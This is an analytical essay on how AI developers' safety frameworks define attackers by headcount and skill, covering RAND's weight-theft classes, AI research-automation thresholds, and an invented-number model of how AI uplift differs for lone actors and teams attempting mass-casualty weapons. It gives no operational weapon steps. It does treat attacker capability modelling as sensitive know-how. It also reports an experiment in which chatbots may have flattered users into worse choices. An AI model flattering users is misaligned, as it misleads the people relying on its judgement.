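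Microsoft's framework has four levels and describes the attacker by education, from a person with a doctorate down to a "low-skilled actor". It never mentions several people working together. Its Medium level includes a model that gives an existing expert some help making a known weapon, a case OpenAI dropped in 2025. xAI relies mainly on numerical test results, which can be precise without describing any attacker.

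G42, a smaller developer from the United Arab Emirates, has the clearest wording. Its biological threshold concerns "an individual with only introductory biology experience", which can only mean one person.

The Frontier Model Forum calls the common element in its members' biological thresholds "non-expert uplift". It states no headcount, and its phrase "individuals or groups" covers both Amazon's lone non-expert and Meta's small cells. The Forum presents the members' thresholds as slight variations on one idea, which is fair as far as skill is concerned. It says the help that matters is help that reduces the "expertise, resources, or time" that low-skilled attackers have traditionally needed. A model that reduced the number of people needed from five to one would fit that description only if people count as a resource.

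### RAND's five classes of thief

Google DeepMind and Anthropic are much more exact about people who might steal a model's weights, because both borrow from RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur et al., 2024) sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC) and compares each class to a number of people working for a certain time with a certain budget.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
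|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1 person, broadly capable in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Amateurs |
| OC2 | 1 person, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people from a variety of professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-backed groups in their ordinary operations |
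| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations |

These figures measure effort, so the actual number of attackers may be higher or lower. A large gang that makes one untargeted attempt belongs in OC2, while a single disgruntled employee belongs in OC3 because he already has access. OC1 and OC2 have the same headcount and differ only in time, money and tools.

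RAND pairs each class of attacker with a security level meant to withstand it. Google DeepMind recommends a strengthened version of level 2 for all its misuse thresholds, level 3 for AI that speeds up AI research and level 4 for AI that automates it. Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 for models that can help with novel weapons or automate research. Neither recommends level 5, so the strongest thief their recommended security is meant to withstand is comparable to a hundred people with a year and $10 million. Anthropic allows the standard to vary, though, with the strongest plausible attackers who haven't accepted an industry-wide safety regime.

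RAND's figures make Google DeepMind's weapons threshold a little clearer. If the threshold's low to medium resourced actors fall short of OC3, they could not match ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million. That is the closest Google DeepMind comes to giving a headcount for these actors, and it covers only their ability to steal model weights.

The increase from level 3 to level 4 also depends on whether a thief would need colleagues, though Google DeepMind doesn't put it that way. It recommends level 3 for a model that speeds up research, partly because it expects the gains to come from models built into a company's working methods, which someone who stole only the weights wouldn't have. It recommends level 4 for a model that can automate research, fearing that anyone with enough computing power could use it to build much stronger systems. A thief would then no longer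 need a research organization, so the weights alone would be far more dangerous.

### Research thresholds measured in colleagues

The three companies also have thresholds for AI that helps build better AI, since faster research could bring every other danger sooner. Each company compares the model with its own staff.

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to what those researchers could do in 2024. If OpenAI had 800 researchers, the model would have to help as much as 800 extra engineers. OpenAI can look up how many researchers it employs and what they finished in 2024, but it must estimate how much more they would have finished with a human assistant each. The 2024 baseline is also hard to apply to researchers who joined later, because OpenAI has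 no record of their work that year.

A model meets Google DeepMind's automation threshold if it could take over everything that "any team of researchers at Google" does to make AI more capable, at roughly comparable cost. "Any team" could mean every such team or at least one of them, and Anthropic's "individuals or groups" is similarly ambiguous. The natural reading is every team, because automating a single team with unusually routine work would be a much smaller achievement. Google could check whether a model meets the threshold by listing these teams, comparing the model's work with each team's, and adding up each team's costs.

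Anthropic's threshold is the highest. Under the first of its two alternative conditions, a model must be able to replace Anthropic's "entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. If Anthropic had 800 such staff and each cost $1 million a year, a model that could do all their work for $4 billion a year would meet this condition. At Google's "approximately comparable" cost, the limit for the same staff would be closer to $800 million a year.

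The thresholds also differ in how much of the staff a model must replace. OpenAI's model acts as an added colleague for each researcher, who still directs the work. Google's replaces a whole team, but it could meet the threshold by replacing one team at a time while the others keep working. Anthropic's must replace everyone at once, including the people who decide what to work on and catch one another's mistakes.

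A known workforce makes these thresholds easier to interpret, but not always easy to test. In 2025 Anthropic had a lower threshold, for a model that could fully automate entry-level AI research work. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would have liked. Models can also change the size of the workforce. If Anthropic stopped hiring engineers because its models did their work, its "entire set" would be smaller, and a later model would have fewer people to replace. None of the three companies states in its framework how many researchers it has, so outsiders can't work out the numbers from the frameworks alone.

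OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a research threshold based on speed instead of staff. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it produces a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps doing so for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that a generation took twenty weeks in 2024. Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold requires only that AI has made progress "substantially" faster than historical rates.

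Anthropic's second condition requires progress at least twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of its methods each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. It must also be plausible that automated research explains much of the doubling, rather than other causes such as "increased headcount". Anthropic therefore has to consider its own hiring to rule it out as an explanation.

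### Anthropic's decision of November 2026

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing, that it had met its research-automation threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author, quotes the filing. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

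The threshold was met under the condition about speed, not the one about staff. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic says it doesn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it calls this assessment uncertain. According to Zinner, the card also says that Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to replacing all the research staff.

This is almost certainly the decision behind later reports that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) attributes that news to the Financial Times and also describes the change in the prospectus. The article is weak evidence by itself, since Techkoll labels it as AI-written and it cites only the newspaper's headline and introduction, but the filing leaves little doubt about which threshold Anthropic meant.

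The measurements were close enough to the threshold to make the decision hard. In August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than double. METR, which saw an unredacted version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July, but agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe. Zinner says most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

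METR's later estimate, from October, was that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. A doubling lies well inside that range. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying that publishing the causes of the speedup could help other companies go faster. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stands relative to its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid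 Slowdown Calls* (2026).

METR's findings also show how much measures of productivity and progress can differ. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), employees who used the company's strongest internal model said they were on average about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI. Taken literally, each had gained the equivalent of eleven colleagues, far more than the single assistant in OpenAI's threshold, yet the company's progress had not quite doubled. The productivity figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so it may be much too high. Even if it were accurate, progress wouldn't speed up by the same factor, because extra labour helps only with the parts of a project that were waiting for labour. In its policy, Anthropic likewise warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling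 the rate of progress.

The decision also affects which attackers a developer should be able to stop. At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry guard against any team of users, however well supported, and against malicious employees, including the chief executive. An executive who misused such a model would be a lone actor with a company's resources. Anthropic's own plans are less demanding and include recording all critical development activity and using AI to look for worrying behaviour by insiders. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

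### Why companies count staff and thieves but not misusers

One reason is that a company knows its own staff. Google DeepMind says it can judge its research thresholds partly by its own progress, because it doesn't expect anyone else to put much more effort into AI research than it does. It can't assume the same about misuse, because outsiders may work much harder than its testers to get dangerous help out of a model.

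This doesn't explain the figures for thieves, who are strangers too. But a security level only has to specify how strong an attack the defence must withstand. A company can roughly reproduce such an attack by hiring ten experienced professionals to spend several months trying to break in, and it doesn't need to know how many real thieves work in teams of ten.

A misuse threshold requires comparing attackers who have the model with attackers who don't. No company can hire ten people to build a weapon, so a developer that wrote "a team of ten" into its threshold would have to use harmless substitute tasks, recruit several teams for each side of the comparison, and pay them all for weeks or months.

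Anthropic does count people when it tests its safeguards against misuse. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal of building an internal system that finds ways around its chemical and biological filters at least as well as the "hundreds of participants" in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. The company says it met the goal in October 2026. The comparison adds up the participants' findings, so it doesn't show what a hundred people could do if they planned an attack together.

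Reluctance to commit to numbers may also be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because Anthropic published a factor of five for the cost of replacing its staff and a doubling for the pace of progress.

### Whether RAND's format would work for misuse

A weapons threshold in RAND's format might cover any attacker no more capable than four science graduates working for a year with $50,000. Developers already use part of this format. In 2025, Anthropic assumed up to a year and some funding, so it would only have needed to specify the number of people and the amount of money.

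The main advantage of RAND's classes is that they are ceilings. OC3 covers attackers up to the strength of ten professionals, so there is no need to decide whether a group of eleven counts or whether a model must help both individuals and groups. A lone graduate is weaker than four graduates with the same time and money, so a ceiling that covers the four would also cover the individual. Eleven amateurs could also fall under OC3's ceiling, while three exceptional specialists might exceed it.

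RAND's particular classes would be less useful, because money, time and skill rise with headcount from OC2 upwards. Neither a lone specialist with years to spare nor a sect with two hundred unpaid members fits well into any of them. For weapons, a developer would do better to describe several attackers who differ in only one respect, such as a lone graduate and a team of four graduates, both with one year and a total of $50,000. It would also have to specify what the graduates studied.

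AI also makes it harder to classify attackers by their number. If one person with a capable model can do the hacking of ten professionals, that person belongs in OC3. RAND's definitions allow for this because they compare the strength of attacks, but a company that reads "ten individuals" as a description of the attackers would underestimate that person. AI's help with hacking could weaken Google DeepMind's argument that the people who most want help with weapons can't steal a model, because a rival company's model might help them steal one.

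That argument would be easier to check if Google DeepMind described its low to medium resourced actors in RAND's units, even roughly. If it said they have, for example, up to five people, a year and $200,000, readers could compare them directly with OC3's ten people, several months and $1 million. They could then ask whether the difference in skills and tools is large enough to keep such a team away from the weights.

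## How team size changes the measured uplift

Whether an AI model gives more uplift to one person or to a team of three depends partly on how evaluators calculate uplift. A simple calculation based on the O-ring theory from economics shows why. Its numbers are invented to show how uplift changes as a team grows, and they don't estimate anybody's real chance of making a weapon.

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) analyses work made up of several tasks, any of which can spoil the whole product. The theory is named after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. Kremer scores each task between 0 and 1 and multiplies the scores instead of adding them. If workers do two tasks half as well as before, output falls by 75%, however well their colleagues do everything else.

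Kremer also assumes that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't do the job of one good one. He counts tasks rather than workers, so the same formula works for one person who does every task and for a team that divides them. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics (2025)* applies the formula to an employer who replaces a member of a team with AI. The paper concerns wages and effort in ordinary workplaces, so only the formula carries over to people planning a crime.

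### One person and three people

Suppose a harmful project has four parts, each needing a different skill. Each part has a 0.9 chance of success if somebody in the group has the skill it needs, and a 0.1 chance if nobody does. The chance that the whole project succeeds is the product of these four chances.

A lone actor with one of the skills has a 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0009 chance of success, or about 1 in 1,100. Three people who each have a different skill have a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0729 chance, or about 1 in 14, which is 81 times as high. Headcount matters in this calculation only through the skills that people bring, so three people with the same skill do no better than the lone actor, and one person with three of the skills does as well as the team.

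### Case A: a mediocre substitute for every skill

Now give both actors an AI model that raises every missing skill from 0.1 to 0.5.

| | Lone actor | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Chance without AI | 0.0009 | 0.0729 |
| Chance with AI | 0.1125 | 0.3645 |
| Ratio | 125 times | 5 times |
| Gain | 0.11 | 0.29 |

The lone actor looks like the greater worry when uplift is measured as a ratio, but the team looks worse when it is measured as a gain. The model makes each gap five times easier to overcome, so the ratio is 5 for the team, which has one gap, and 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 for the lone actor, who has three. The lone actor's gain is smaller because they start from almost nothing, and 125 times that is still fairly small.

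Both results are correct. The ratio shows how much the model has changed what an actor can do. The gain is the better measure for estimating harm, because it shows how many extra successes to expect from a given number of attempts. The model adds about 112 successes per 1,000 attempts by lone actors and about 292 per 1,000 attempts by teams.

Evaluators can rarely let people finish a whole project, so they often test the stages separately and count the successes. This third measure gives yet another result. The lone actor would complete an average of 1.2 of the four stages without the model and 2.4 with it, while the team would go from 2.8 to 3.2. The lone actor therefore gains three times as much as the team by this count, although the team's chance of finishing the project rises 2.6 times as much as the lone actor's. Even if evaluators measure every stage perfectly, stage scores can show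 a larger gain for the actor whose chance of finishing rises less.

The ratio is also hard to measure. Among 500 lone actors without the model, the expected number of successes is less than 0.5, and there is a 64% chance that nobody succeeds, which would leave evaluators with no baseline to divide by. The ratio also depends on how finely evaluators divide the work. If the project needed six skills instead of four, a lone actor with one of them would have five gaps, and the same model would multiply their chance of success by 3,125. Kremer makes a similar point about a waiter, whose work could count as one task done at 0.97 or as three tasks done at about 0.99 each.

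Companies report uplift as a ratio. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that by mid-2025 the company's measurements suggested models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. If a model doubles the chance of finishing the whole project, it adds 0.0009 to the lone actor's chance and 0.0729 to the team's. If it instead doubles the chance of success on each missing skill, the lone actor becomes eight times as likely to finish the project and the team only twice as likely. Amodei doesn't specify which kind of doubling he means, or whether he is describing a person or a team.

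If the model is good enough, the lone actor has a larger gain than the team as well as a larger ratio. This happens once the model raises every missing skill to about 0.85, because it is then nearly as good as the colleagues the lone actor lacks.

### Case B: a full replacement for one specialist

In the second case, the AI model has a specialist's knowledge of one subject and no knowledge of any other. It raises one missing skill from 0.1 to 0.9 and leaves the others unchanged. This case resembles Anthropic's threshold for a well-resourced team that lacks a top specialist.

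| | Lone actor | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Chance without AI | 0.0009 | 0.0729 |
| Chance with AI | 0.0081 | 0.6561 |
| Ratio | 9 times | 9 times |
| Gain | 0.007 | 0.58 |

The ratios are now identical, but the gains are further apart than in Case A. The lone actor still fails more than 99 times in 100 because two other gaps remain. The team had only one gap and now succeeds about two times in three. Evaluators who tested only lone actors would probably conclude that the model was harmless, which is nearly true for lone actors but not for the team.

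The team gains nothing if the model supplies a skill that one of its three members already has, while a lone actor who lacks that skill still becomes nine times as likely to succeed. If every actor's skills are a random selection of the four, the model fills a gap for three in four lone actors but only one in four teams. Even so, the average gain in the probability of success is about 0.005 for lone actors and 0.15 for teams.

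### What each recruit costs

So far, adding members has only helped the team, but every recruit could also give the plot away. Suppose that each one brings a 20% chance that somebody exposes the plot before it is finished. A team of three has one planner and two recruits, so its chance of success is multiplied by 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The chance falls to 0.047 without AI, 0.23 in Case A and 0.42 in Case B.

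Exposure lowers the chances with and without the model by the same proportion, so the team's ratios don't change. The gains fall by 36%, to about 0.19 in Case A and 0.37 in Case B, but are still larger than the lone actor's.

The AI model also changes whether recruiting is worthwhile. Without it, a recruit who fills a gap multiplies the planner's chance of success by nine, or by 7.2 after accounting for the risk of exposure. With the model in Case A, a recruit raises the skill only from 0.5 to 0.9, which multiplies the planner's chance by 1.44 after the same adjustment. Recruiting is still worthwhile, but only if the risk of exposure per recruit is below 44%, compared with 89% without the model. If the model were as good as a specialist in every skill, recruiting would never be worthwhile.

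The baseline for a lone actor therefore depends on whether they could recruit a team instead. A planner who could find all three missing specialists would have a chance of about 0.34 without any AI, even after accounting for exposure, which is three times the lone actor's chance with the model in Case A. But few planners have this option. Kremer points out that when skills depend on one another, firms find it worth interviewing several candidates for one job. Someone planning a mass killing can't search for people this way, so the right baseline is usually the lone actor's small chance of succeeding alone without the model.

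### Many lone actors and few teams

The total danger also depends on how many actors of each kind there are. Suppose 100 lone actors and two teams of three make an attempt, and the teams run the same risk of exposure as before. The table gives the expected number of successes.

| | 100 lone actors | Two teams of three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Case A | 11.25 | 0.47 | 11.72 |
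| Case B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.65 |

Without AI, the two groups are equally dangerous. In Case A, lone actors account for 96% of the total danger with AI, even though each team gains more from the model than each lone actor does. One team is as dangerous as 52 lone actors without AI, but only as dangerous as two with it. In Case B, both groups become nine times as dangerous, so each still accounts for half.

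A developer that looked only at the gain per actor would therefore focus on teams in both cases, and in Case A it would miss nearly all of the new danger. Google DeepMind's wording about additional expected harm comes closest to describing the total, though calculating it also requires an estimate of how many people would try.

The table treats every success as equally harmful. A team may attempt something larger than a lone actor would, and in Case A the two groups would again be equally dangerous if a team's success did about 24 times as much harm as a lone actor's. That is a large difference for a weapon that doesn't spread by itself, and with a contagious disease, the size of the team that releases it may hardly affect the harm.

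### Assumptions about how failures happen

The calculation uses Kremer's assumption that mistakes in different tasks are independent. This is doubtful when one AI model fills several gaps for the same user. Somebody who is good at getting useful help with one stage is probably good at getting it with the others, and somebody who can't recognize a bad answer will be stuck at every stage. In the extreme version of Case A, the model's help works for all three gaps half of the time and for none of them the other half. The lone actor's chance of success is then 0.45 instead of 0.11, while the team's stays at 0.36. Assuming independence may therefore understate the lone actor's chance.

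An actor who notices a failure may also be able to try again. Kremer considers a version of the theory in which workers catch mistakes at one stage before wasting effort on the next. If both actors can attempt every skill twice in Case A, the lone actor's chance of success rises from 0.11 to 0.42 and the team's from 0.36 to 0.73. But a beginner may not notice that a stage has failed, and someone who lacks the skill may fail the second time for the same reason as the first.

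The order of the tasks also affects uplift. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps and finds that the gains from AI depend on both how many steps it can do and whether those steps are adjacent. If a step lies in the middle of a run that AI can otherwise complete by itself, a firm may give that step to AI even though a human would do it better. A lone actor would benefit more from a model that could do two successive stages than from one that could do two separate stages, because with separate stages they would have to understand each result well enough to continue from it.

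### What the record shows about lone actors and cells

Ackerman and Pinson (2014), in *An Army of One*, used two databases of CBRN cases involving non-state actors to compare lone actors and autonomous cells with formal terrorist organizations. The lone actors and cells plotted less often than the organizations, on a smaller scale and with cruder means, which fits a calculation in which missing skills hold people back. The lone actors and cells also appeared to match their ambitions to their capabilities. The calculation leaves this out because it gives everyone the same four-skill project. A lone actor who chose a project that needed only the one skill they have would succeed nine times in ten.

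*CBRN terrorism by non-state actors*, a summary of a talk by Pinson from the terrorism research consortium START, covers 458 events between 1990 and 2011. Of those involving lone actors and autonomous cells, 51% became actual attacks, compared with 42% for formal organizations. The calculation would predict a far lower rate for lone actors if they had attempted the same projects as organizations, so they may have chosen easier ones.

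The difference might also arise because an organization has more members who could give a plot away. But the result is weak. Lone actors and cells made up 14% of perpetrators, and if that corresponds to roughly 64 events, a gap of nine percentage points could easily be due to chance. The data also exclude undiscovered plots, and an event that became an attack didn't necessarily achieve what the attackers wanted.

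START's figures don't show how much each additional person raises the risk of exposure, so they can't confirm the invented figure of 20%. They suggest, though, that a flat 20% per person would be too high for large groups. At that rate, a group of twenty would keep only 1.2% of its chance of success, yet 42% of the organizations' events reached the stage of an attack. Organizations may vet their members or tell only a few of them about a plot. Either practice would make exposure depend more on how many people know about the plot than on how many belong to the organization.

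START groups individuals with unaffiliated cells, including those that other organizations may have influenced, and Anthropic's threshold similarly covers "individuals or groups", so neither category separates one person from three. A person who acts alone may also have help. According to CNA's *Affiliation Instead of Loneness* (2025), people can now radicalize and act "independently" while extremist groups and networks online influence, inspire and support them. In the calculation, an online contact who supplied one missing skill would help a lone actor as much as the model does in Case B, but might also expose them.

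The invented numbers of 100 lone actors and two teams don't match the past either. If 14 lone actors and 86 teams made attempts, in line with START's shares, the teams would account for about 20 of the 22 expected successes in Case A. But the share of lone actors varies between movements. The Jamestown Foundation describes far-right CBRN terrorism as mostly the work of lone actors undirected by any group. More importantly, past shares come from a period when a lone actor had little chance of succeeding with a difficult weapon, and no database includes the people who would have tried if they had thought they could succeed.

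### A large group that failed and an expert who acted alone

Aum Shinrikyo, the sect behind the 1995 sarin attack, shows that a large headcount doesn't fill a skill gap. In *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, Bleek calls its biological program the most extensive uncovered outside a government. The program failed even though the sect had money, members and years of time. The sect kept trying after repeated failures, but more attempts help only if they can go differently from the earlier ones.

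The evidence on Aum is unusually direct because CNAS's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a report led by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, drew on long interviews with important members, some of them on death row. Earlier analysis had concentrated on the sect's chemical attacks and strange beliefs, according to the NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Aum had enough skill to succeed with chemical weapons but not with biological ones.

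The other case is the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and sickened 17 in the United States. In 2010 the US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a biodefense researcher, "acted alone" in planning and carrying out the attacks. Ivins died while the Justice Department and the FBI were preparing to prosecute him, so no court tested the evidence. If the attribution is right, one expert did what a large and wealthy sect could not. A lone expert with three of the four skills has the same chance of success as the team of three before the risk of exposure is counted, and a higher chance afterwards (0.073 against 0.047), because nobody else knows about the plot.

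Bleek counts these as the only two known non-state efforts of their kind. Two cases can't establish how success depends on group size, and Ivins, as a biodefense researcher, had training that almost no lone actor has. The cases support the view that skill matters more than headcount, and show why people who want to cause mass deaths have rarely managed it.

### Ability and motive

Amodei takes that rarity as a sign that the ability and the motive needed to cause mass deaths may tend not to occur in the same person. Someone able to release a plague is probably highly educated, disciplined and well employed, with a lot to lose. Someone who wants to kill strangers is more likely to lack the discipline or the skill. Exceptions such as Ivins become famous because they are so unusual. Amodei fears that AI will break this pattern by giving the "disturbed loner" the ability of a PhD virologist.

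Suppose one malicious expert has three of the four skills, and 100 malicious novices have one each. Without AI, the expected number of successes is 0.07 for the expert and 0.09 for all the novices together. In Case A, these figures rise to 0.36 and 11.25. The danger shifts toward the more common novices, which is why Amodei writes that defending against destruction means defending against "the most numerous threats", likely to be smaller actors.

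However, Amodei's comparison with a virologist understates how much AI would have to help for his argument to hold. A virologist has only one of the four skills. If a loner starts with none of them and AI makes them only as good as a virologist, their chance of success rises ninefold, from 0.0001 to 0.0009, but they would still almost certainly fail. The risk Amodei worries about requires AI to help with every stage, as in Case A. He describes it that way elsewhere in the essay, where the model guides an average person through the whole process over weeks or months.

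One objection is that many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to contradict a negative link between ability and motive. Amodei replies that only able people succeed at hard attacks, so successful attackers will be able even if most people with the motive are not. He contrasts this with school shootings, which take little ability and which less able people do commit. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument hard to test until hard attacks have already become easier.

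Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a news article about Amodei's argument, worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices, because they thought a disgruntled researcher with AI was more likely to succeed than an untrained person. They are right about individuals in the calculation, where the expert's chance of success in Case A is more than three times the novice's. Amodei can still be right about the total risk if there are enough novices, so the disagreement is partly about how many people would try.

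Transformer also reports that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Motive seems to be scarcer than skill among trained people. This doesn't show how common motive is among the far larger number of people without training, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

### Physical work, tacit skill and coordination

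AI systems that give advice can't do physical work for a lone actor. Suppose two of the lone actor's three missing skills are manual, so the model can only raise the third, to 0.5. The lone actor's chance of success is then 0.0045, five times what it was but still tiny, and 100 such people produce 0.45 expected successes instead of 11.25. Two teams that lack only the third skill produce 0.47, as in Case A. This limit removes most of the danger from lone actors but none from teams that can already do the physical work. The formula also leaves out time. One person doing the work of four takes longer, and so has more time in which to be discovered or give up.

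Tacit skill is practical knowledge that people can't put into words. Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that written instructions, whether from a textbook or an AI model, leave this knowledge out. In one Soviet case, a production facility needed five years to produce a weapon despite having extensive instructions from the institute that designed it. The facility's staff could fill the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work alongside them. She adds that beginners can't tell when a model's advice is wrong.

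Her argument counts against both the lone actor and the team. She describes communal knowledge, which people create by working together. It exceeds the sum of what they know separately and tends to disappear when they part. No single person can have it, so AI that replaced each missing specialist might still not replace the team. But three strangers who have just formed a cell don't have it either. Covert programs also learn slowly, because secrecy keeps their members from sharing what they know. If communal knowledge were a fifth factor, fixed at 0.5 for both actors with or without AI, every ratio in the tables would stay the same and every gain would halve. If AI helped a team build it faster but couldn't give it to a lone actor, the team would gain more.

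Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier and may create a false sense of security. One of their two examples, a Norwegian ultranationalist who did complex chemical work to make an explosive, shows that one determined person can sometimes acquire practical skill without a team. But he made an explosive, not a living organism, and he succeeded without AI, so the example is better evidence of how high the barrier is than of how far AI lowers it. Jasper Götting of SecureBio gives a different reason for doubt in Transformer's article, suggesting that people may call some knowledge tacit only because they can't hold so many scattered pieces of information in their heads, which a language model can. Experiments can test this. The trial of 153 novices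 that Transformer describes found no significant help from mid-2025 models.

A project has to coordinate its stages as well as its people. According to Ouagrham-Gormley, each stage of a biological program requires different skills, and a delay or mistake in one can undo the others, so fitting the stages together is difficult in itself. A lone actor has no colleagues to coordinate but must still fit the stages together alone, a fifth skill that the calculation omits. Secrecy makes coordination harder for groups. She notes that the mere prospect of an inspection or police activity could lead the programs of Aum Shinrikyo, Iraq and the Soviet Union to pause work, move equipment or destroy documents. A team can therefore lose much of its progress without anyone being caught, and the simple exposure figure omits this loss because it counts only plots that end.

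### Patience

Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument, which he has rarely seen anybody raise, is that people who gain the ability to carry out a biological attack may not use it. Most individual attackers are disturbed and unpredictable, and they may lack the patience for a process that takes months even with a model's guidance. A biological attack may also not appeal to them because it could infect them and is hard to aim at particular people.

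Patience affects the calculation by changing the number of attempts. If only four of the 100 lone actors in Case A persevere, they produce 0.45 expected successes, about the same as the two teams. The conclusion that lone actors dominate depends on how many of them persevere, which nobody has measured, and a modest change in that number reverses the result.

Amodei considers this flimsy protection, because only one person needs to have the motive and millions of people will have access to the models for years. He would still bet that an attack won't happen as soon as one becomes widely possible. He adds that ideological terrorists are often willing to spend a lot of time and effort, and gives the 11 September 2001 hijackers as an example. But those nineteen men worked for an organization that paid for their training and kept them committed to the plan, so they are better evidence that teams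 can be patient than that people acting alone can.

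## Evidence on whether AI can replace a missing team member

The O-ring calculation assumed, without evidence, how well a model fills a gap in somebody's skills. Experiments can measure this, but most test only people working alone or only people working in teams, so they can't compare the model with the colleague it might replace. The best experiment that tests both took place at Procter & Gamble, a household goods company.

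### One person with AI against two people without it

Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, ran one-day online workshops for the company's staff between May and July 2024. They randomly assigned 791 professionals to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. The task was to propose a solution to a real problem in the participants' own part of the business, such as a new product or new packaging. Judges scored each proposal's quality from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or with what help. The 2025 working paper gave the number of participants as 776, which is how many provided complete data.

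| Who wrote the proposal | Number of proposals | Average quality, compared with one person without AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 154 | Baseline |
| Two people without AI | 115 | 0.24 higher |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 higher |
| Two people with AI | 126 | 0.39 higher |

The last column is in standard deviations, which measure how much the baseline group's scores varied. In percentage terms, compared with one person without AI, two people scored about 6% higher and one person with AI scored nearly 10% higher.

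One person with AI therefore matched a pair without it. The average was 0.13 higher for the person with AI, but this gap is small compared with the uncertainty. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a range from about 0.1 in the pair's favour to 0.35 in favour of the person with AI.

The model raised the scores of people working alone by 0.37 and those of pairs by only 0.15, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Evaluators who tested only pairs would have found no clear uplift from a model that plainly helped individuals. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that about 60% of the individuals' gain came from the model doing what a colleague would otherwise have done, and the other 40% from help that benefits pairs too. They call this split indicative because pairs and individuals use AI in different ways.

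The data also include something close to a missing specialist, because some participants developed new products regularly and others rarely did. Without AI, two of the less experienced employees working together scored only 0.02 higher than one working alone. One of them working with AI scored 0.32 higher than one without it, about the same gain as a pair got when at least one member had the experience. This fits the idea that a team benefits more from its members' skills than from their number, and that a model can supply some of those skills. But the estimates for the less experienced group rest on only 218 proposals. The missing colleague was also an ordinary employee with relevant experience, far less expert than the world-leading specialist in Anthropic's CB-2 threshold.

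When working alone without AI, researchers tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. This difference disappeared when they had AI, perhaps because the model supplied the other department's point of view.

AI didn't supply a colleague's judgement about which idea to pursue. Each person or pair wrote five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their own best idea about half the time, while participants with AI did so only about 37% of the time. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that chatbots may flatter their users, or that people think less hard about ideas they didn't come up with. The participants with AI still finished with better proposals because their five ideas were better to begin with. Somebody attempting a dangerous project alone might fare worse, since choosing the wrong approach could set them back months.

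Pairs using AI were also more likely than individuals using AI to write one of the best proposals. About 15% of these pairs wrote a proposal that ranked in the top tenth, compared with about 8% of individuals with AI and 6% of individuals without it. The difference between pairs and individuals with AI falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, but it matters for capability thresholds, which concern rare and difficult successes. Average results can make a lone person with AI look closer to a team than they would be on a very hard task.

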